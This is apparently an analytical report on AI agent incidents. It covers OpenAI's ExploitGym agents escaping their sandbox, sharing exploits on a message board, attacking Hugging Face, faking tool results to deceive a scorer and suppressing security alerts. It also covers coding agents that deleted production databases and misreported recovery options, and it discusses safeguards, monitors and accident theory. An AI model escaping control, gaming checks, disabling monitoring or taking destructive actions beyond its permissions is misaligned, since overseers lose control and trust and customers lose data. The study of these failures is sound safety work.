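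On 19 July another alert led responders back to ExploitGym, and this time they stopped the runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials, and it had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

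The alert on 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore discovered what its agents had done to another company partly because they had also attacked OpenAI. The public first heard about the May activity on 5 August, when, according to Fortune (2026), a safety researcher and a security engineer from OpenAI described it together at the Black Hat security conference. The public learned three weeks later that colleagues had seen some of the activity at the time.

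### A curiosity, an outage or an intrusion

OpenAI has published almost none of its employees' reasoning, a gap that Mowshowitz (2026) criticised in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. This account of how the staff understood these events is therefore partly a guess, based on what people in their jobs usually look for.

A researcher who trains models would probably see the note of 12 May as a curiosity. Models often find unintended ways to earn a reward, which is called reward hacking, and OpenAI describes combating it as a constant effort. The company also trains some agents to work together through an official tool, so it was not strange in itself for agents to write to each other. The obvious fix was to repair the task with the missing file.

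The people who run the package store saw the crash on 4 July as an outage. Their job was to restore service, and rebuilding the store would do that regardless of what the agents were using it for.

Security staff would normally treat a network scan as a sign of an intruder. On 27 June, though, the scan was traced to ExploitGym, a hacking test. That identified the source but did not show that the test allowed the scan. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack a particular program, and OpenAI's research network was not the target.

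Together, these observations were a stronger warning than any one of them alone. An agent working alone has to find a hole in the sandbox, and what it learns usually disappears when its run ends. Agents with a message board can share what they find and combine it with other agents' discoveries. Anyone who knew about the board therefore had reason to doubt that closing one hole would be enough.

Repairing the package store changed what the agents could reach, but not the habits they had learned in training. Some agents had earned rewards during training after probing parts of the system they were not supposed to use, and OpenAI's later review found that this behaviour became more common over the course of one training run. The agents that started the new board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was open. To address these habits, someone would have had to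 tell the training staff that a familiar kind of cheating had become a security problem.

The test results held another clue. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible. The first notes in May had come from agents that could not complete their tasks. During the July attack, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. It is unclear whether the staff who ran ExploitGym knew what stuck agents had done in May.

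OpenAI similarly wrote that new kinds of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognising them can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training teams.

### Whether structural secrecy explains it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a useful idea for cases like this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The night before the launch, some of them argued that cold weather would make the problem worse, but NASA's most senior officials did not hear about it.

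Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can keep people from knowing or understanding what their colleagues know, even if nobody hides anything. Specialists divide up the work, each group interprets events in its own terms, and reports lose detail as they move upwards. Vaughan also warned that signals which look obvious after a disaster may have seemed weak or routine at the time.

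The idea fits some parts of OpenAI's history better than others.

| Date | What the staff involved knew | What they apparently lacked | Does structural secrecy fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | The board and the disallowed internet access | Unknown | Impossible to tell without knowing whom the team told |
| 27 June | The board and its use as a way into the network | Perhaps the internet access seen in May | Partly, but they already had good reason to stop the run |
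| 5 July | The takeover of the package store | The board, which colleagues had seen twice | Well |
| 17 July | The attack on Hugging Face | Any sign that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Badly, since apparently nobody at OpenAI knew |

The events of 5 July are the best fit, but they don't show a clear division between researchers and security staff. On-call responders had identified the board only eight days earlier, so the information was lost within incident response as well as on its way from the May team. A poor handover between shifts would explain that just as well as a division between departments. The May team might itself have been a security team.

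The missing fact also might not have changed the decision. Responders already had evidence that agents in a hacking test had taken control of a shared service, and the tests still resumed two days later.

Mowshowitz writes that on several occasions, including in late May, an OpenAI team saw the board and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone senior. OpenAI's documents support only part of this. Staff decided on 27 June to let the run continue, but for late May OpenAI describes only what the team saw, not what it decided.

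A rival explanation is that senior people heard the warnings and chose speed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times investigation. Two employees reportedly emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. If this is accurate, structural secrecy cannot explain this case, because the concern reached top executives.

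But the emails, as summarised, were about monitoring in general and did not mention the board, so both explanations could be right. Pressure to release models may explain why nobody was watching these tests closely, and structural secrecy may explain why the leaders in July did not know what their colleagues had seen. Vaughan's account of Challenger also combined organisational barriers with schedule pressure.

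Staff may also have taken the warnings less seriously because they had seen similar ones before. According to The Decoder, Reuters reported that staff had earlier found notes an agent had written, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch them. Vaughan called a similar pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the rules because it has not yet caused a disaster.

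OpenAI is not quite consistent about the early signals. Its technical report says they "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the companion post says they "should have". California's attorney general sued the company in November, and the state has called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has tested these claims yet.

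The hindsight defence is fairly strong for May, when the team may have seen only one agent behaving oddly. It is much weaker after 5 July, because the agents had already taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure and nobody needed to imagine a new kind of threat.

### Safeguards that covered other work

OpenAI had several safeguards that might have stopped the attack or raised the alarm earlier, but it had not extended them to these tests. After the incident, it estimated what each would have done.

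| Safeguard | Where OpenAI used it before the incident | OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Customer products | Would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym output |
| Product system prompts and harnesses | ChatGPT and Codex | Can reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold |
| Auto-review of tool calls | Codex | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested |
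| Monitors that read a model's reasoning | Most internal coding and many training runs | The current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |

The classifiers are the least informative entry because, as in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI could not have left them on and still measured hacking.

The system prompt is more interesting because telling a model to stay within bounds need not stop it from attacking its assigned target. OpenAI compared its product setups with the short, generic prompts it uses for research models. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI had locked away the model that led the attack, so it may come from a different model. In the real incident, ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to use only one specified flaw, but the agents spent days trying to get around that rule.

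Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, which leaves a different gap. The agents wrote the first notes in May through a service they were allowed to use, with a login OpenAI had supplied. Auto-review might have caught the later attacks, but it would probably have missed the start of the message board. OpenAI has not said how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

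The reasoning monitors look like the most relevant safeguard, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused more on internal coding than on research workloads, and that the monitors did not run on the July evaluations. They covered "many" training runs, but OpenAI doesn't say whether these included the runs in which agents first built the board. If so, either the monitors missed the behaviour or nobody acted on it.

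The estimate of more than a day's warning also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques during the investigation specifically to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. Even if the estimate is right, the warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Responders received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

OpenAI's documents do not show who decided which safeguards would cover which work. Several layers of safeguards protected customers, while the tests relied mostly on the sandbox. The people responsible for each setting could naturally have thought it was well protected, but this is an inference.

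### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved, and three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board during the July attack and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

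Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They attacked Hugging Face less to find test answers than to learn how an automated scorer worked, in case it also checked how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so this effort could not have improved their scores.

This finding shows that a shared board can greatly change an incident. One agent organised much of the early work and assigned tasks to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help the rest. A responder who saw only one transcript would have missed most of this.

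The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which agents had faked the results of tool calls. These were small tests, apparently meant to deceive the scorer rather than human reviewers. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which supports OpenAI's plan to monitor it.

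The evidence does not establish who knew what. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned remedies. METR's researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm its claims. The only detailed account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

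OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It acknowledges that its researchers worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. The researchers noticed mistakes and overly charitable interpretations in the agents' work, and they could not rule out deliberate deception.

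OpenAI first agreed to two days of access, then invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much more complete set of transcripts. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the dates were narrow and that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents.

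Relations became more difficult in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on the company's investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The former employees feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

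### The 30-minute rule and a shared response plan

OpenAI's remedies include stricter isolation for research work, fewer routes to the internet and regular automated attacks on its own defences. Two other changes deal more directly with the missed warnings.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

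These limits would let an agent keep working for about an hour. In the Hugging Face attack, agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, but an hour is still long enough to steal credentials or publish private data.

The new rule also makes uncertainty a reason to pause a run. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. But the June responders may not have felt uncertain, because they had traced the alert to a hacking test. If staff can call an alert a false positive once they know which test caused it, the new rule would have let that run continue too.

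The second change, in the last part of the technical report's action plan, should help with that problem. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Those examples would cover what responders found on 27 June, whichever test was responsible.

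The procedure also covers concerns that employees raise, so the May team would have had a clear way to report its observation. It will specify which teams must join a response, which might have brought people who knew about the board into the discussion on 5 July. It will also establish who can pause work or approve a restart. In its account of 7 July, OpenAI does not say who made that decision. OpenAI says it wants "clear visibility and ownership" for safety, security and alignment concerns, which suggests that ownership was not clear enough before.

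Much of this was still a plan in August. In November, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The statement does not show whether the framework has worked in a real incident.

European law may not require companies to report incidents involving unreleased models. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins once a model is on the market, and the research model that led the attack was never put on the market.

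The 30-minute rule also depends on the alert arriving. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. According to Boone's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's plan includes automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work, so that responders don't assume nothing is wrong when a monitor has been disabled.

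## When the developer trains the model and the customer sets its permissions

OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face and also ran the sandbox they escaped from. When a company sells a model, different organisations usually handle training and access. The developer trains the model to behave well in general, and the customer decides which accounts, files and databases it can reach. Other companies are often involved too, such as one that sells a coding agent built on the developer's model or one that stores the customer's data.

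*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the two kinds of work to parts of a river. Downstream safety is the traditional practice of assessing a system in the setting where people will use it, such as particular roads and speed limits for a self-driving car. Upstream safety covers questions that don't depend on any one use, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. When an agent deletes the wrong database, the damage happens downstream, but the behaviour that led to it comes partly from upstream.

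### One command, two databases

Most software companies keep at least two databases. The development or staging database holds test data that programmers change freely, and the production database holds the live records the business depends on. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to clear the tables and load fresh sample data. Someone might do this several times a day in development, but in production it would wipe out the company's records.

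On Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent, a setting called DATABASE_URL holds the database's address. According to Replit's documentation, this setting has one value in the editor and another in the published app. A script that clears the database at that address is therefore harmless in the editor but disastrous in the published app. Refusal training can't separate the two cases, because a model that declined to clear tables would be useless to programmers. A permission rule that matches the text of commands can't separate them either, because the text is the same in both.

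A developer can find out how its model generally behaves, including how often it deletes things without asking, whether it checks an address first, and whether it obeys a clear prohibition. But the developer can't know which of a clinic's databases is live, whether last night's backup worked, or who may approve a deletion. The clinic should know all this, but it usually knows much less about the model.

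Customers can pass on some of what they know. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the reviewers in three coding agents missed far fewer forbidden actions. But this doesn't work for some customers, because they don't understand their own systems.

### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had ordered a freeze on code changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands in response to empty results from some database queries. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually.

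The agent could reach the live records because Replit had chosen to use one database for both the preview and live versions of the app. SaaStr, its customer, had assumed that the two versions were separate. In its announcement of the later fix, reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit confirmed that its apps had until then used a single database for both. Lemkin therefore could not have told the agent which database was live.

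Replit accepted the blame, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund. Within days, Replit announced automatic separation of the two databases, easier restoration, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss an app without changing it. The company also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation to make wrong answers about backups less likely. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode could enforce a freeze.

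According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. This is a much firmer limit than any instruction in capital letters. Some risk remains when a customer publishes an update, because structural changes the agent made in development, such as deleting a column, carry over to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer's approval, so preventing data loss at this stage again depends on a person reading a prompt.

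Customers can also undo the separation. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user found separate databases "a little annoying" and asked for the old arrangement back. Another suggested pointing the live app at the development database. An agent working in development would then change live data again, even with Replit's restriction on the production database still in force.

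### Amazon's outage and the argument over Kiro

Amazon makes the coding agent Kiro and also uses it internally, so it was both developer and customer in an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro change a system that customers use to track their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

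Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but the engineers involved did not.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it denied the newspaper's report that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that users must configure what Kiro can do and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

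Amazon is right that Kiro could not have done the damage without those permissions, but the agent's choice is still relevant. An engineer with the same access might have found a repair that kept the service running, and Amazon doesn't discuss in its post why Kiro chose deletion. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. The company sells Kiro to outside customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the product worked properly.

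Amazon's remedies included staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production. The peer review requirement suggests a more specific diagnosis than "user error". Kiro had inherited an engineer's access without the review by a colleague that normally went with it. Under the label "user error", as under Anthropic's "operational failure", the people who set permissions are responsible for the fix.

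### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

Four companies were involved in an accident on 24 April 2026. PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses, used a coding agent from Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the accident in a long post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

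The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). To do so, it searched for an access token (a kind of password for software), found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command. The volume held the production database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

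Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the model had no harmful request to refuse. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its rules. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced the action, though Crane presents this one as a confession. The system rule the agent quoted was about git, a program for managing versions of code, and did not explicitly mention databases. Still, Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own rules should have prevented the deletion, but neither did.

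Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete a disk. He complained that Railway did not let customers limit a token to particular operations, environments or resources. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens did exist, but conceded that Railway had not made the right choice obvious.

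Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, which contradicts part of Crane's complaint. But he mentions limits on particular kinds of action only for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf, so a token limited to PocketOS's production environment might still have been able to delete the disk there.

Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that people could change their minds, but its API carried them out immediately. A week after the accident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for both. Railway also recovered the database, according to Abdelwahab, but by then Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails.

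Railway's chief executive had told Crane that this shouldn't be possible and that "we have evals for this". Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but a different agent deleted the disk. A host can test its own agent thoroughly without knowing what a customer's agent will do with a token it finds.

### Who could have prevented the damage

The table compares the safeguards that might have helped in these cases. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts.

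| Safeguard | Who controls it | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A model that checks before deleting | The model's developer | Could have prevented all three accidents, but no developer can guarantee it |
| Separate live and test data | The platform or the customer | Would have protected SaaStr's records; did not protect PocketOS, because the token reached beyond staging |
| Narrow access rights | The customer, within the host's options | Would probably have prevented the AWS outage; would have helped PocketOS if the token had covered only web addresses |
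| A second person's approval | The customer | Might have stopped Kiro; would have helped PocketOS only if it covered ordinary shell commands |
| A delay before deletion becomes final | The host | Would have let PocketOS reverse the deletion, whatever the agent believed |

The delay is perhaps the most useful of these, because it works even if the model's guess is wrong and the customer picks the wrong token. But it would not help the clinic, since nobody can recall patient records from a stranger's inbox.

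Similar accidents continued after these fixes. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. Its user had given it unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

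*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells security products for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. We can't tell from this count how often agents cause accidents unless we also know how many tasks they completed safely.

### What customers agree to

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) distinguish "Outputs", meaning Claude's responses, from "Actions", such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. Users are responsible for all Actions. They also acknowledge that an Action may not work as intended and that they should check it before relying on it. As far as the law allows, Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater.

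These terms apply to individuals, and businesses sign different ones. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business that uses a beta feature can recover at most $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. Anthropic's terms for schools make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purposes and where a human should review them.

Software companies commonly limit their liability like this. The terms determine who bears the loss, but they don't help customers predict what an agent will do. A car-rental firm whose bookings have disappeared is even further from the decision, because it may have no contract with the model's developer.

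A developer may also see little of how customers use its model. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, where, under the terms, Anthropic ordinarily has no access to their inputs or outputs. The exception is "Covered Models", a category Anthropic designates, whose use it may record and review for safety. For other models on those platforms, Anthropic may learn about an accident only if somebody reports it.

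Standards bodies assign customers much of the same work and give more practical advice. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, names tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges among the main risks of agents. Its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications recommends minimal permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends that the system receiving a command check whether to allow it, instead of leaving that decision to the model. PocketOS's token passed Railway's check, but the check allowed far too much.

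In its voluntary risk-management framework, NIST, the American standards agency, asks organisations to establish the context in which they will use an AI system and to document who is responsible for its risks. The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on deployers, including competent human oversight, monitoring and record-keeping, but these apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring. An agent that tidies a company's database would not usually count as high-risk, even if it could do serious damage.

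Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* recommends more specifically that a company using agents have a named owner who is responsible for each agent's assumptions about its surroundings and certifies that the test system is not connected to production. The company should also have someone with the authority to stop an agent at three in the morning. The first recommendation fits SaaStr's case well, since checking the connection would have revealed that there was only one database. A two-person business may struggle to follow the second.

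### Whether safety is a property of the model

The case for making deployers responsible starts from the fact that models lack information they would need to recognise misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, with phishing as their main example. A phishing email may just ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline, as millions of honest emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model writing the email never receives, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must mostly lie outside the model, for example in email scanners.

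*AI Safety Is a Category Error* takes the idea further with a system that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system can do nothing except label pictures, however clever or malicious its model is. This is true, but a coding agent restricted that tightly would be safe and worthless, because people buy agents to do many things that nobody listed in advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. Unlike a phisher, who hides the context from the model on purpose, a customer who wants to keep a database has every reason to supply it, and an agent can often look up what it doesn't know. Missing information explains only part of what went wrong, because in two of the three accidents the model had relevant instructions. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and PocketOS had written safety rules. The freeze was about code, but it would be strange to read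 it as permitting the model to wipe the database.

A developer can train a model to check before taking an irreversible step, and measure whether it does, without knowing anything about a particular customer's databases, because checking is a general habit. Models clearly differ in such habits. In Anthropic's deliberately provocative hacking challenge, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than Claude Opus 5. That gap is hard to explain if safety depends only on the surrounding system.

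Customers also can't easily measure these habits themselves. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a destructive mistake in fewer than one task in 1,000, a customer would need to run about 3,000 test tasks without a single such mistake. The model fees could be small, as they were for *Mind the GAP*, but building a realistic copy of the company's systems and judging the results is expensive, and the customer would have to repeat the work whenever the developer released a new model. PocketOS had bought what Crane considered the best model available and had written safety rules for it. A firm of that size seems unlikely to have run further tests.

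Even with an excellent model, customers would still need to protect themselves against its mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something important once in 100,000 tasks, and customers together give it a million tasks a day. About ten customers will lose something important each day, while nearly all the others will conclude that the agent is perfectly reliable. The developer could reduce the error rate but could not promise zero, and it can't back up customers' systems that it can't access.

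Narayanan and Kapoor admit that responsibility becomes messy once safety is no longer a property of the model. They cite the legal principle of the least-cost avoider, which places responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. It gives fairly clear answers in these cases. Replit could separate its databases far more easily than Lemkin could discover that they were shared. Railway could add a delay within a week. At AWS, the easiest fix was probably to narrow one role, which supports Amazon's account of the outage as far as permissions go. At the clinic, the easiest fix would be to limit the agent's account to the right patients. The principle is harder to apply before an accident, because the company with the easiest fix may not know that anyone needs it. Railway had offered its customers a 48-hour delay for deletions made by hand, and extended it to deletions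 made by software only after an agent had deleted a customer's database.

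## The Swiss cheese model and its critics

Railway's missing delay is a weakness that does no harm until something else goes wrong. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, built a theory of accidents around such weaknesses. Most people know it as the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and a hazard gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up.

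AI researchers use the Swiss cheese model to explain why a company needs several safeguards. It may not explain a failure in which every team did its own job, and some well-known writers on safety have rejected it altogether.

### Reason's theory of accidents

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) drew on a run of disasters in the 1980s, including the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of Challenger and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium. He argued that accidents like these need several causes at once, none of them enough by itself. Some are active failures, the errors and rule-breaking of front-line people such as pilots or control-room staff, which do damage immediately. Others are latent failures, decisions by people further away, such as designers and managers, which can lie dormant for years until a local event triggers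 their effects.

As evidence, Reason cited an analysis of 387 root causes behind events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them. In *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the model and its critics, Larouzee and Le Coze note that investigators find more latent causes the further back they look, so the 8% partly reflects how far back these investigators looked.

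In the 1990 paper, the slices were still five flat "planes": senior decision-makers, line managers, the conditions for good work (such as trained staff and reliable equipment), the work itself, and the defences. Only the last consists of safeguards. The other four are the organisation, where Reason expected most of the trouble to start. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew the overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air-accident bureau, later compared the model to cheese.

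Reason's 1997 book has two diagrams, which the sociologist Hopkins reproduces side by side in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). The fuller diagram shows a row of barriers above a triangle containing unsafe acts, the local workplace and the organisation. One path runs from the organisation straight to the barriers, because management can weaken a safeguard without anyone at the front line making a mistake. Hopkins puts both space shuttle accidents in this category. The simpler diagram, which became the famous one, shows only the slices. Some holes are active failures and others are latent conditions, but the diagram doesn't show where either kind comes from.

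By then Reason had replaced "latent failures" with "latent conditions", on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's choice not to tell models to leave real people alone was reasonable for earlier models but became dangerous as models improved.

The Swiss cheese image reached a wide audience through *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors. In it, Reason added that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. He also wrote that latent conditions can have two effects. They can make people more likely to err, as understaffing and time pressure do, or leave lasting holes in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps where the mosquitoes breed.

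### The picture in AI safety writing

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the Swiss cheese model to show how layers of defence can make up for one another's weaknesses. The layers include safety culture and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 also uses a Swiss cheese diagram to explain defence in depth. The advice to layer safeguards is sound, because a safeguard that misses some cases is still worth having if another catches them.

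The diagram by Hendrycks and his co-authors shows safety culture as one slice among several, so a company with a poor culture appears to have lost one layer and kept the rest. In Reason's theory, the organisation lies behind all the layers, and a single decision can make holes in several of them. Pressure to release a model quickly could, in the same month, shorten the tests, delay monitoring and make staff reluctant to stop a run. Hendrycks and his co-authors write about organisations at length, so this criticism applies more to their diagram, which people are likely to remember, than to their argument.

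People also interpret the Swiss cheese picture differently. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a survey that showed it, without any text, to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. Most understood that a slice was a protective barrier and a hole was a failure. Only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes, and half thought the arrow through the slices led to an error rather than to harm. Few chose adding a barrier as a way to improve safety, although that is the main lesson AI researchers draw from the picture.

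### Whether the model is a row of dominoes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the harshest criticism. She thought Reason had merely relabeled the chain of events in the domino model of H. W. Heinrich, who wrote about industrial accidents in the 1930s. Heinrich drew five dominoes, running from a worker's ancestry and social environment through personal fault and an unsafe act to the accident and the injury. When the first domino falls, it knocks over the rest.

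Hopkins answers that the logic is different, because a falling domino is enough to topple the next one, while a hole in one slice does nothing to the next slice, which will normally stop the hazard. Each hole is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Leveson also charged Reason with looking for a single root cause, dwelling on human error and overlooking decisions made years earlier. Reason's texts contradict all of these charges, since latent failures are by definition old and he insists in the 1990 paper that accidents have several causes.

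Hopkins, writing for a volume in Reason's honour, suggests that ambitious theorists attack the leading figures in their field to make a name for themselves. Larouzee and Le Coze add a commercial motive. Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting company, and rivals selling their own methods stood to gain from calling the model obsolete. None of this determines who is right, but Hopkins is clearly right about the dominoes.

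Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, objected on more philosophical grounds. He placed the model in a tradition going back to Descartes and Newton, in which every effect has an equal cause and the past determines the future. He argued that ordinary work is nothing like that, because disasters can grow out of small, unremarkable decisions. Hopkins replies that Newton's third law is about forces, not the relative size of causes and effects. Pulling a trigger, for example, takes very little force but can have a large effect. An investigator can also work out that an accident would not have happened if a door had been shut, without needing to predict the future. Dekker's point about small decisions is true, but Reason would have agreed with it.

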